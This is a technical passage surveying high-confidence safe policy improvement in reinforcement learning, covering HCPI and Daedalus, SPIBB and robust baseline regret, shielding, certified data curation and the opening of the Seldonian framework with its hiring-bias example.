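2. If πc is bad, meaning that ρ(πc) < ρ−, it passes only when L ≥ ρ− > ρ(πc). L is a valid lower bound for πc, so this happens with probability at most δ.
3. This is true for every possible search set, so it is also true on average over search sets: Pr( the algorithm returns a bad policy ) ≤ δ.

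An algorithm that searches and tests on the same data fails at step 1, because no part of the data is independent of the candidate.

Setting aside a fifth of the data to search for a candidate leaves a smaller test set, which widens the variance term of the bound by 12%. Setting aside half would widen it by 41%. Choosing the truncated bound's threshold also uses some of the test set. Of 1,000 trajectories, 200 go to the search, 40 to the threshold and 760 to the bound. The 1/5 share is a rule of thumb, and Thomas lists finding a better way to choose it among his open problems.

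The guarantee is relative to the number ρ−, which has to come from somewhere. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set it to an estimate of the initial policy's performance. If that estimate is too low, a candidate can pass honestly and still be worse than the policy it replaces. When the baseline policy collected the data, the user can avoid this by bounding the difference between the two policies, as Karampatziakis and colleagues do for gated deployment. For a trajectory with return R and importance weight w, the quantity

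wR − R

has expected value ρ(πc) − ρ(πb), provided the log covers every action the candidate might take, and a lower value otherwise. The candidate passes if the lower bound on this difference is at least zero. The difference can be negative but never falls below −1, so adding 1 to every value makes it suitable for the truncated bound. It also varies little when the two policies are similar, because w is then close to 1.

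### How the search scores a policy

The proof holds for any method of choosing a candidate, including a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. But the policy with the highest predicted performance is often a poor choice for the test. It may differ so much from the behavior policy that its importance weights have high variance and its lower bound is far below its true performance.

Thomas and colleagues therefore have the search predict the result of the test. Let m be the number of trajectories in the test set. For each policy π it considers, the search uses its own data to predict the lower bound L̂(π) that m trajectories would give. For the truncated bound and the t-test, this means inserting m in place of the sample size in the formula. For the bootstrap, it means drawing m trajectories in each resample. The score is

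f(π) = g(π) if L̂(π) ≥ ρ−, and f(π) = L̂(π) otherwise,

where g(π) is the weighted importance sampling estimate of the policy's performance.

Suppose the floor is 0.5. Policy A has an estimated performance of 0.9 but a predicted bound of 0.3, so its score is 0.3. Policy B has an estimate of 0.6 and a predicted bound of 0.52, so its score is 0.6 and the search chooses it over A. If no policy seems likely to pass, the scores are all predicted bounds, and the search picks the policy that comes closest to passing. The bias of weighted importance sampling doesn't affect safety, because g is used only to choose the candidate, not to test it.

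The algorithm searches for the highest-scoring policy with CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimizer that repeatedly samples sets of policy parameters and moves towards those that score well. CMA-ES needs no gradient, but it must score every policy it samples, and with the bootstrap each score takes 2,000 resamples. Thomas and colleagues count the computing time among their method's main drawbacks.

### When the search fits the noise

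The separate test keeps bad candidates from passing, but it doesn't make the candidates good. In the advertising example, a fifth of the log is 400 visitors, or 8 of each type. A search using so few visitors would select a policy with an estimated performance of about 0.70 when its true performance is 0.5. Such a candidate looks certain to pass the test and then fails. Because the test set can be used for only one candidate, the user has then missed a modest improvement if one was available.

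The remedy in the 2015 paper is to keep the candidate close to an initial policy π0, normally the one already in use. The search considers only mixed policies of the form

μ(a|s) = α · π(a|s) + (1 − α) · π0(a|s),

where π can be any policy and α is between 0 and 1. If π0 takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixed policy's probability for that action must lie between 0.2 and 0.7. A small α prevents overfitting but also rules out large improvements. In one-step problems the loss is exactly proportional: with α = 0.2, the user gets a fifth of the gain that π would bring.

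The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation within the search set. It divides the search set into k parts, where k is 20 or half the number of trajectories, whichever is smaller. For each α it tries, it searches on all parts but one, scores the resulting mixed policy on the part it left out, and repeats until each part has been left out once. It then runs the search on the whole search set with the α that had the best average score. None of these steps uses the test set, so the proof still applies.

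Mixing also limits the importance weights. If π0 collected the data, the ratio for each action is 1 − α + α · π(a|s)/π0(a|s), which stays close to 1 when α is small. In the example with two equally likely actions, α = 0.2 keeps the probability of either action at or below 0.6, so a thousand 20-step trajectories from π0 are worth more than 450 from the mixed policy.

Thomas found that when data were plentiful, cross-validation sometimes restricted the search more than necessary and gave slightly worse policies than an unrestricted search. In his preliminary tests, candidates predicted to pass the safety test still often failed it, which suggests that the predicted bounds were too optimistic even with cross-validation.

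### The experiments of 2015

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on three simulated problems with δ = 0.05. One was a 4 × 4 grid where each move subtracts 1 point and a run ends after at most 10 moves. On this problem, the algorithm started from a hand-made policy with a performance of about 0.22. The other two were mountain car and an advertising simulator built from a Fortune 20 company's data.

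On mountain car, the results for a single use of the algorithm depended heavily on the bound:

| Trajectories | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | The truncated bound never allowed a change of policy; the bootstrap already gave improvements |
| 400 | The truncated bound gave improvements if the search used cross-validation |
| 900 | The truncated bound gave improvements without cross-validation |
| 5,000 | All three bounds (truncated, t-test and bootstrap) led to an optimal policy |

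The t-test needed less data than the truncated bound and more than the bootstrap. In Thomas's later tests on the grid, only the bootstrap with cross-validation changed the policy when given 50 trajectories, but every version improved it when given 700. Cross-validation helped the truncated bound a great deal in these tests but made the bootstrap slightly worse with 700 trajectories.

The paper also reports how often the algorithm accepted a policy below the floor over repeated runs on each problem. For every choice of bound, the observed error rate was zero on the grid and in the advertising simulator, and below 0.6% on mountain car. The advertising result is weak evidence because it comes from only 10 trials, and seeing no errors in 10 trials is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 26%. All three problems also hardly test the safeguard, because the algorithm can make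 an error only when it proposes a policy below the floor, and the initial policies left plenty of room to find better ones. A harder test would start from an optimal policy and set the floor at its true performance, so that accepting almost any change would be an error.

With the truncated bound, the safety of a single use follows from the proof and doesn't depend on these experiments. The experiments show that the method could find improvements with hundreds of trajectories instead of millions, at least on problems with short trajectories or similar policies. Thomas warns that the method still couldn't handle problems with long trajectories or very different policies.

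### Repeated improvement

A company that has adopted one better policy will want to look for another. *Daedalus*, which Thomas and colleagues named after the mythical father who told Icarus to fly carefully, repeats the algorithm in rounds. It keeps a list of accepted policies, which at first contains only π0. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the policy on the list with the highest estimated performance and record β trajectories, where the user chooses β.
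2. Add a fifth of them to the search set and the rest to the test set.
3. Choose a candidate from the search set and test it on the test set.
4. If it passes and its estimated performance is higher than that of every policy on the list, add it to the list and empty the test set.

Running better policies also produces more useful data, because their trajectories give more information about even better policies. On mountain car with 200 trajectories and either approximate bound, running the algorithm once gave an average performance of about 0.6, while a repeated version reached between 0.7 and 0.86.

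The guarantee applies to each round separately: the probability of adding a policy below the floor is at most δ in any one round. Over k rounds, the probability of doing so at least once can be as high as kδ. With δ = 5%, that limit is 50% after ten rounds and 100% after twenty, at which point it guarantees nothing. The original paper gave the limit for k rounds as 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ, which was already in his dissertation, and credited Dohyun P. Kim with finding the mistake. The mountain-car runs used up to 900 trajectories in batches of 50, or 18 rounds, so the correction raises their limit from 10% to 90%.

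The correction uses Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. The erratum leaves open whether the smaller limit 1 − (1 − δ)^k also holds, because all the rounds share a search set. For ten rounds, that limit would be 40%. It does hold, even with a shared search set, if every round has a completely new test set. Each test then errs with probability at most δ whatever happened before, so the probability of no error in k rounds is at least (1 − δ)^k. But Daedalus empties its test set only after accepting a policy. After a failed test, it adds new data to the old test data, so successive tests share data.

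The floor in these experiments also stayed at the initial policy's estimated performance, so every later policy had to beat that estimate but not necessarily the policy it replaced. A user can raise the floor after each improvement, but this makes the test harder to pass and relies on another estimate.

### Why old test data bias later tests

Emptying the test set after each improvement means the next test starts with only a few trajectories. Thomas and colleagues therefore also propose *Daedalus2*, which never empties it. All the repeated results in their paper, including the error rates above, come from this version.

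Step 1 of the proof fails after Daedalus2 accepts its first policy, because the second candidate depends on data used to test it. The first round's test set, D₁, determines whether the first candidate passes, and therefore which policy runs next. That policy produces the search data that determine the second candidate. Daedalus2 then tests this candidate partly on D₁, so the importance-weighted returns from D₁ may no longer have the right expected value for it.

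Thomas and colleagues argue that the effect is small. D₁ influences later candidates mainly through a single yes-or-no answer, and they expect the truncated bound to be conservative enough to more than offset this. The argument is plausible for a few rounds. If D₁ influenced the second candidate only through the pass-or-fail result, then for fixed search data and random choices that candidate could be one of only two policies, one for each result. Each would pass wrongly with probability at most δ, so the second test's error probability would be at most 2δ. But the number of possible sequences of results doubles with every round, and by the sixth round this argument gives a bound of 32δ, which is useless for δ = 0.05 because it exceeds 1. Daedalus2 also uses the test set to estimate which policy on the list is best, so the test data can influence later candidates through those estimates as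 well.

Daedalus2 with the truncated bound keeps the per-round guarantee until the policy first changes, because π0 generates all the data up to that point, regardless of the test results. After that, the procedure relies on an informal argument, even when each individual bound is exact.

### Ways to keep the guarantee

The most direct fix is to collect a new test set for every round and divide δ among the rounds. A user who plans ten rounds and wants a total error of 5% tests each candidate at 0.5%. In the truncated bound, ln(2/δ) rises from 3.7 to 6.0, which widens the variance term by 27%, so each test needs about 62% more data for the same margin. If the number of rounds is unknown, round i can use δ/(i(i + 1)), because these amounts (δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on) never add up to more than δ.

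With a confidence sequence, whose bounds hold at every sample size, the user can test one fixed candidate after every new record without dividing δ among the tests. The sequences of Waudby-Smith and colleagues also remain valid when the behavior policy changes, as it does whenever Daedalus adopts a new policy. The user still has to fix the candidate before collecting the records used to test it. A new candidate needs a share of δ and a new sequence that starts from later data.

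Dividing δ in the same way allows several candidates to be tested in one round, so the outcome depends less on a single guess. Thomas suggested this in 2015 as an alternative to his single test. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) splits the data and gives each of L candidates an error probability of δ/L in a bound based on the normal distribution. With ten candidates and a total error probability of 5%, the margin is 2.58 standard errors, compared with 1.64 for a single candidate. In *CSPI-MT* (2024), which chooses cutoffs for threshold policies, testing several candidates helped when the choice of cutoff needed to be more robust.

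Dividing δ equally is wasteful when the candidates are similar, because errors in their tests tend to occur together. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) addresses this problem for a system that generates N answers and returns the highest-scoring one. The candidates are different values of N, all evaluated on the same data. The method computes lower bounds on their improvements over N = 1 that hold simultaneously and account for the dependence between them. It picks the candidate with the strongest bound, or uses N = 1 if no bound is positive. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

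### Using all the data for both jobs

Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, question whether to split the data. They consider one-step decisions where the possible gains are small compared with the noise. A policy that looks good in the search set then often fails in the test set, because the two sets give different results. Testing thousands of candidates doesn't solve this, because dividing δ among them makes every test too weak. They instead select a policy in a way that depends so little on any individual record that they can test it on the same data.

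The method uses a definition of stability from differential privacy, the study of how to publish results without revealing individual records. A randomized selection method is ε-stable if changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. For each candidate in turn, the method computes lower bounds on its changes relative to the baseline, adds random noise to the lowest bound, and keeps the candidate if the result exceeds a noisy threshold. It stops when it has kept a set number, such as ten. It then recomputes their bounds without the noise and returns the candidate with the best estimated gain among those whose bounds are all positive. If there are none, it returns the baseline.

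The final bounds use all n records but must hold at a smaller error probability than the user's α:

α′ = (α − d) · exp( −nε²/2 − ε · √( n · ln(2/d)/2 ) ),

where d can be any number between 0 and α. With ε = 0.1/√n, the setting in their experiments, and the best choice of d, an overall error of 10% requires bounds at about 8%. The bounds also have to allow for the ten candidates the method may keep, but no longer for all the others. A smaller ε makes α′ larger but requires more noise, so the method may keep the wrong candidates.

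In a test on text-message notifications with 2,949 candidate policies, Cho and colleagues report that their method found acceptable policies up to four times as often as other approaches, including data splits like those in the 2015 algorithm. The method still needs some separate data, because the list of candidates has to exist before selection starts. Most of the roughly 1.2 million text-message records went into building the list, leaving only about 13,000 for choosing and testing.

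### Safe exploration in search and classification

Search engines and similar systems make updates so often that a separate study for each one is impractical. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, automate the whole process for one-step decisions. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) starts with the existing policy in charge and a copy of it that learns. After every decision, it adds the context, the action, its probability and the reward to the log and adjusts the learning copy. It then computes a lower bound on the copy's performance and an upper bound on that of the policy in charge, both from Maurer and Pontil's inequality. As soon as

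lower bound (learning copy) ≥ upper bound (policy in charge),

the copy takes over and begins to collect data of its own. To avoid going through the whole log each time, SEA keeps a running total of reward divided by action probability for every combination of context and action. It can use these totals to estimate any policy.

Their theorem states that at any time t, SEA avoids deploying a policy worse than the current one with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The 2δ, which is 10% for δ = 0.05, allows for a failure of either bound. The proof applies the inequality to the learning copy as if it were a fixed policy, but SEA trains and tests the copy on the same log, so the inequality doesn't apply. Even if it did, the guarantee would cover only a single time t, and SEA runs a test after every decision, up to ten million times in the experiments. The inequality also requires independent records,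 but once a learned policy has taken over, later records depend on earlier ones.

Jagerman and colleagues tested SEA in 2020 on three text and digit classification data sets and three data sets for ranking search results, with simulated clicks. SEA did not deploy a worse policy in any run. On one ranking data set with nearly random clicks, a method that learned by showing users its current best ranking lost an average of 0.014 per search over ten million searches, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. SEA kept the old ranking and lost nothing. On another data set with equally noisy clicks, SEA's caution made it miss an improvement. It again kept the old ranking, while the other method gained 0.085 per search.

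They also ran a version without bounds, which deploys the learning copy whenever its estimated performance is higher. It was just as safe in every experiment and often improved faster. After 10,000 decisions on a collection of newsgroup messages, it had made about 1,900 more correct classifications than the old policy would have, compared with 1,100 for SEA. These results therefore give no evidence that the bounds prevented harm. The experiments may have contained few situations in which a learning copy with a higher estimate was actually worse.

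A user who wants a guarantee can repair SEA with the methods above. At intervals, the algorithm would freeze a version of the learning copy and start a confidence sequence for the difference between it and the deployed policy, using only records collected after the freeze. The copy could keep learning from every record. Each frozen version would get its own share of δ, so freezing versions more often would make the decision on each one slower.

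## Safe improvement without importance sampling

High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), the 2015 algorithm that tests one candidate policy on held-out data, either accepts the whole candidate or keeps the baseline, even if the candidate makes good changes in common situations and risky ones in rare situations. The main alternative restricts the search itself, changing the policy only where the log contains enough data and copying the baseline everywhere else. It uses an estimated model of the environment and no importance weights, so the amount of data it needs doesn't grow exponentially with the number of steps.

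The guarantee includes some slack, written ζ. If πb is the baseline, the returned policy π must satisfy

Pr( ρ(π) ≥ ρ(πb) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, a hospital accepts a 5% risk that the new policy lowers the recovery rate by more than two percentage points. The guarantee weakens as ζ grows, and when returns lie between 0 and 1, every policy meets the condition for ζ = 1.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

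The best-known algorithm of this kind comes from Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, and goes by the initials SPIBB. ("Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline and has nothing to do with the statistical bootstrap.) It has five steps:

1. Count how often each action a occurs in each state s in the log.
2. Estimate a model of the environment from the observed rewards and the observed shares of next states.
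3. Mark every state-action pair with a count below a threshold N∧ as rare, and fix its probability at the baseline's, πb(a|s).
4. In each state, add up the baseline's probabilities for the other actions and give the whole sum to the one with the highest estimated value.
5. Recompute the values for the new policy in the model, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records of patients in the same condition, and its doctors choose among four drugs. The threshold is 10.

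| Drug | Baseline probability | Patients | Recovered | SPIBB probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 600 | 70% | 0 |
| B | 0.390 | 390 | 80% | 0.990 |
| C | 0.006 | 6 | 100% | 0.006 |
| D | 0.004 | 4 | 25% | 0.004 |

An unconstrained search would give everyone drug C. If C really works half the time, the recovery rate would fall from about 74% to 50%. Six recoveries out of six would then have a probability of 1 in 64, and a log with hundreds of rare pairs will probably contain several such flukes. SPIBB moves the patients on drug A to drug B, which raises the estimated rate to about 80%. It leaves the use of C and D unchanged, so the hospital misses out if C is in fact a cure.

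Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. Here it would drop drug D and give B to 99.4% of patients. The variant has no proof of safety, because it can drop a drug on evidence as weak as four patients, but it did better than the original in most of their experiments. They suggest that the baseline's actions tend to be better than average, so moving probability towards its more common actions usually helps. When the data came from a policy that acted at random, the original did slightly better.

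### The bound on the loss

For the original algorithm, the slack is

ζ = (4 · Vmax / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · ln( 2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ ) ) − predicted gain,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, Vmax is the largest size a return can have, and the predicted gain is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the estimated model.

The proof starts from the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated next-state probabilities are within ε of the true ones for all frequent pairs at once, where ε is the square root in the formula. Over the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), errors of that size change the estimated performance of any policy SPIBB may choose by at most 2εVmax/(1 − γ). The baseline is one of those policies, so the estimated difference between its performance and the new policy's can be off by up to twice as much.

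Because the estimates are accurate for every allowed policy simultaneously, the search can use the whole log, and the policy it selects needs no separate test. The argument still holds when some actions are rare, because the proof treats whatever the baseline does between two free choices as part of the earlier choice, and the log shows their combined effect. This step works only if the baseline collected the data.

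### Thresholds far below what the theorem needs

If the predicted gain is small, solving the formula for the threshold gives

N∧ = ( 32 · Vmax² / (ζ² · (1 − γ)²) ) · ln( 2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ ).

The main test problem of Laroche and colleagues is a grid of 25 squares with four moves, a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 at the goal, so Vmax is 1. For ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the data would have to contain a move from a given square about 33 million times before the algorithm could change the policy there. The experiments mostly set this threshold to 10 or 20. With a threshold of 10, the formula gives a slack of about 180, although no policy can lose more than 1.

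A follow-up, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), also sets the threshold to 10, because that value seemed to offer the best compromise in the experiments. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) describe a tighter bound from 2023 as the best known. It avoids the factor 2^|S| but still requires about 13 million observations for the grid.

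The theorem needs so much data because it allows for the worst-case error in every state at once, with all the errors pushing in the same direction. Errors in a real log partly cancel. A user who applied the theoretical threshold would also almost never change the baseline. In practice, users therefore tune the threshold, and the evidence that a low one is safe comes from experiments. The theorem holds at every threshold, but at the low values used in practice, its bound on the loss exceeds the largest possible loss.

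### Robust baseline regret

SPIBB developed from a method that Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, proposed. They too estimate a model and use the counts to limit its error for each state-action pair. This defines a set Ξ of environments consistent with the data. They then look for the policy with the best guaranteed advantage over the baseline:

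max over π of [ min over ξ in Ξ of ( ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(πb, ξ) ) ],

where ρ(π, ξ) is the performance of π in environment ξ. The baseline scores zero, so the solution can't be worse than the baseline in any environment in the set.

This formula evaluates both policies in the same environment ξ. In an example from the paper, the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in a well-understood state, and both then pass through a poorly understood state that is worth either 10 or −10. The new policy's total is 11 or −9 and the baseline's is 10 or −10, so the new policy is better by 1 in either case. A test that compares the new policy's worst case (−9) with the baseline's best case (10), which occur in different environments, rejects the new policy.

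The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Even finding the worst environment for one fixed policy is NP-hard. Petrik and colleagues therefore assume that the model has no error for the actions the baseline takes, which makes the problem tractable. They argue that a log from the baseline usually contains plenty of data on those actions. This approximation gave the best results in most cases in their 2016 experiments, which covered a grid that modelled customers of a website (40 runs) and energy trading with a battery (5 runs). Treating the estimated model as correct could produce policies much worse than the baseline when data were scarce.

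Laroche and colleagues object that the approximation has no proof. They also point out that if the baseline sometimes takes every action, the assumed error is zero everywhere, so the method would treat the estimated model as exact. The second objection is sound for randomized baselines, which usually produce the logs that contain useful alternatives. SPIBB uses a simple rule that runs about as fast as ordinary model-based learning, but it does not search for the best guaranteed advantage.

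### SPIBB against HCPI

In the 2019 conference version of the paper, Laroche and colleagues compared SPIBB with HCPI and other methods on the 25-square grid. A move succeeds 75% of the time and otherwise goes in another direction. The baseline has a performance of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They generated data sets of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, repeated the procedure 100,000 times, and reported the learned policies' average performance over all runs and over the worst 1% of runs.

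SPIBB did better than HCPI on both measures. HCPI made few changes when data were scarce and stayed well short of the best policy when data were plentiful, although even its worst runs were close to the baseline. The worst runs of the SPIBB variant stayed above the baseline, while the original SPIBB fell slightly below it only with 10 trajectories and a low threshold.

However, this HCPI differed considerably from the 2015 algorithm. Laroche and colleagues used the t-test because they found the truncated bound too conservative and the bootstrap too slow. They tried values of δ from 0.1 to 1 and chose 0.9 as the best compromise, a confidence level of 10%. Their version also mixes a learned policy with the baseline in eleven proportions and returns the mixture with the highest lower bound, instead of testing a single candidate. Neither algorithm in the comparison therefore had a useful guarantee.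 The results still show that in a small, fully observed problem, ignoring rarely tried actions uses data more efficiently than reweighting whole trajectories.

They also ran the harder kind of test that the 2015 experiments lacked, with randomly generated problems and baselines that were already close to optimal. In the worst 1% of runs, every method except SPIBB was unsafe by their standard. That standard is lenient, since it accepts a loss of half the distance between the baseline and the best policy. They justify this by the slack in the theorem, but with a threshold of 10 that slack is large enough to allow any loss.

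For problems with continuous states, where exact counts are useless, a version of SPIBB replaces the count with a sum of similarities to logged states and trains a neural network. The theorem doesn't cover this version. In a simulated helicopter task with 10,000 to 30,000 logged transitions, ordinary deep Q-learning performed well below the baseline. The SPIBB version improved on the baseline on average, and also in the worst 10% of runs when the threshold was at least 8.

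### Pooling data from similar situations

One way to reach a higher threshold is to count each record toward several state-action pairs. For example, a robot may slip with the same unknown probability on every square of an icy floor. Engelen and colleagues let the user declare which state-action pairs share the same transition probabilities, then pool those pairs' counts. If 50 squares share a slip probability and the log has 8 moves from each, SPIBB treats all 50 pairs as rare, but the pooled count is 400. They also remove an action in advance if its best possible outcome is worse than what the agent can guarantee by acting differently.

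They tested the methods on five simulated problems, with 1,024 random seeds for each and a threshold of 200. Pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on two of the problems, the grid and a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions reduced it by a factor of about 100 on the two problems where it applied. A more exact method of removing actions was impractical because one program took six hours to decide about a single state-action pair and another had not finished after twelve hours.

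A drawback of pooling is that one wrong estimate affects many states. On three of the problems, some runs ended below the baseline, and the drops were larger with pooling than without it. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 in the game made the drops smaller. Engelen and colleagues stress that every drop was within the allowed loss ζ, but at a threshold of 200, ζ was about 41 in the game and 2,895 in a taxi-driving problem. The same formula gives about 25 for the 25-square grid, where the whole scale is 1, so staying within ζ is little reassurance.

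### Shielding

SPIBB's guarantee compares the new policy's average return with the baseline's. It doesn't limit how often the new policy reaches a dangerous state, and a policy that copies a dangerous baseline will also be dangerous. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) therefore adds a shield, a filter that removes actions before the search begins.

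The user specifies which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible. For each possible transition, the method computes an interval around its estimated probability with a margin of

√( ln(2/δ_T) / (2 · N(s, a)) ),

where δ_T is the total error probability divided by the number of possible transitions. It then calculates, for the worst probabilities within the intervals, the best achievable chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state first. The shield removes an action if this chance is below a safety threshold, and SPIBB optimizes over the actions that remain.

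The intervals can be wide. With 500 possible transitions and a total error probability of 5%, a pair with 200 observations has a margin of 0.16. An action with an estimated risk of 1% could then have a true risk as high as 17%, so the shield must treat its risk as 17%. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 50,000 observations of the pair.

The shield also assesses risk only from the current state onward, without counting risks already taken. Suppose the threshold is 95% and an action has a 5% chance of immediate disaster but is otherwise harmless. The shield allows the action every time, and a policy that takes it ten times has only about a 60% chance of surviving. Galesloot and colleagues accept this limitation to keep the computation tractable.

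In reported experiments on four benchmarks, shielding prevented unsafe policies in most cases. It also improved average and worst-case performance over plain SPIBB, especially with little data. Shielding could plausibly increase return when unsafe states also reduce reward, because the shield then prevents some of the mistakes SPIBB could make.

### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, apply the statistical test to the data instead of the policy. They assume that people cannot specify the cost of each action but can say which of two short clips looks safer and whether a whole trajectory exceeded a cost budget. A model trained on the comparisons gives every trajectory a safety score. The method keeps the trajectories that score above a threshold and trains a policy to imitate them.

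To choose the cutoff, the method draws 200 trajectories at random and labels as unsafe those that exceeded their budget. It starts with the top 15% of scores and tests whether more than a quarter of the selected trajectories could be unsafe. About 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories fall in this group, and the selection passes if at most 4 of them are unsafe. The method then tries lower cutoffs in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. It can wrongly certify a cutoff only if the first bad cutoff in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most δ (0.1 in the experiments), so it doesn't have to divide δ among the tests.

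On 15 simulated driving and movement tasks, the resulting policies kept their average cost within budget on 12. The method certified its selection on only four tasks, and all four policies were well within budget. On the other 11, it reported no certificate but still used a cautious selection. One of these 11 policies had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20.

Haroon and Fleming also tested the common practice of giving more weight to individual transitions that look good, which differs from importance sampling. It failed even when they supplied the exact cost of each step. On two tasks, the policies had costs of 235 and 169 against a budget of 20. They attribute this to the fact that avoiding a hazard takes a sequence of coordinated actions, which is broken up when steps are weighted separately.

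The certificate covers only the share of unsafe trajectories in the training set. It doesn't bound the cost of the policy, which may imitate safe behavior badly, or guarantee an improvement over the baseline. A user who needs either guarantee still has to test the policy.

### Abstaining where good policies disagree

*Policy Learning with Abstention* combines the two approaches for one-step decisions between two treatments. On the training data, the method finds the policy with the highest estimated value and any others that are nearly as good. Where these policies disagree, the evidence is weak, so the learned policy may abstain and leave the choice to the baseline. A small bonus for abstaining controls how often this happens. The method then tests the combined policy on held-out data with importance weights, as HCPI does, using the approximate bound described earlier. It tries five bonus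 sizes and returns the first policy that passes. Falling back on the baseline makes the test easier to pass, because people for whom the two policies agree contribute zero to the estimated difference between them and so add no noise.

In experiments on synthetic data, the paper compares this method with two versions of HCPI, one using finite-sample confidence intervals and the other a t-test. A third baseline applies the same held-out test to the policy with the highest estimated value. At δ = 0.05, the abstaining method's error rate was at or below 5% over more than 2,000 repetitions. With 500 records or fewer, the third baseline did best. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining method found improvements most often and had the largest average gain. Each setting had only 100 repetitions, so an observed error rate of 5% in a single setting would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

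### When to count and when to reweight

The two-action example allows a direct comparison of the theoretical data requirements. The behavior policy picks each action half the time, the evaluation policy picks action 1 with probability 0.9, and the user wants a margin or slack of 0.1 at 95% confidence. The comparison assumes that the log covers all states equally and uses γ values of 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9875, which correspond to horizons of 5, 20 and 80 steps.

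| States | Steps | Trajectories for importance sampling | Trajectories for counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11,000 | 160,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 33 million | 650,000 |
| 100 | 20 | 33 million | 1 billion |
| 100 | 80 | more than 10²⁰ | 4 billion |

The importance sampling figures use Maurer and Pontil's inequality for one fixed candidate, while the counting figures cover every policy at once. The number of trajectories importance sampling needs doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows very quickly with the number of steps. For counting, four times as many steps require only four times as many trajectories, because the threshold rises by a factor of 16 and each trajectory supplies four times as many observations. Counting needs many more trajectories when there are more states, since each state-action pair needs its own observations and the threshold also rises.

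Counting therefore suits problems with long horizons and few states, such as a machine with a few recorded conditions. It also requires knowing the full state, which the advertising system's 31 numbers don't give. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 2 billion combinations, and nearly all of them would be missing from the log. Importance sampling is better for large or partly observed problems with short horizons.

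When the horizon is short enough, a user can run SPIBB with a low threshold on one part of the log, then test the resulting policy on the rest with HCPI. If the test uses an exact bound, its guarantee doesn't depend on SPIBB's threshold.

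## The Seldonian framework: constraints on the learning algorithm

The guarantees described so far protect only the policy's average return, which isn't enough when a policy can raise its return while causing a harm that the return barely measures. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019), a *Science* article, lets users write constraints and extends the approach from policies to predictions. An earlier version, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), lacks the experiments on classification. The name "Seldonian" comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* who works with probabilities, whereas Asimov's robots follow absolute laws.

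### A bias that more data won't remove

Thomas and colleagues begin with an invented hiring problem. An employer wants to predict applicants' aptitude from a score for the quality of their résumés. Half the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. Aptitude has a mean of 1 in group A and −1 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The résumé score is the applicant's aptitude plus random noise, which also has a standard deviation of 1. The employer knows none of this and has only the records of 1,000 past applicants.

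Ordinary linear regression minimizes mean squared error, and with enough data its prediction is 2/3 of the score. Its predictions average 0.67 for group A, whose true average is 1, and −0.67 for group B, whose true average is −1. The groups' mean errors therefore differ by 0.67, in favour of B. The regression is not given applicants' groups, the records are balanced and accurate, and more of them would give the same line. The objective causes the gap because, when scores are noisy, minimizing squared error pulls every prediction towards the overall average, which hurts the group above it.

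The supplement also claims that no predictor, linear or not, has a lower error than predicting 2/3 of the score. This is wrong because a mixture of two normal distributions isn't normal. The best prediction for a score x is (x + tanh(x/2))/2. This prediction still leaves a gap of about 0.65, so the argument still holds.

An employer who notices the gap could subtract a penalty, λ times the gap, from the objective, but would then have to find a suitable λ. The employer could also restrict the search to lines with a small gap, but which lines those are depends on the unknown distribution of applicants.

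### Constraining the algorithm

Let Θ be the set of possible solutions, such as lines, classifiers or policies. The standard approach to machine learning looks for the θ in Θ that maximizes an objective f(θ). Thomas and colleagues instead state a problem for the person who designs the algorithm, the Seldonian optimization problem:

maximize f(a) over algorithms a in A, subject to Pr( g_i(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ_i for i = 1, …, n.

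An algorithm a takes a data set D and returns a solution a(D). A is the set of algorithms the designer considers, and f(a) now measures how useful an algorithm is. Each g_i is a user-defined measure of undesirable behavior, and a positive value means the behavior is unacceptable. The hiring constraint could be g(θ) = |gap(θ)| − 0.1. Finding the best algorithm is generally intractable, so the designer only has to satisfy the constraints while trying to make f(a) high. An algorithm that satisfies the constraints is called Seldonian.

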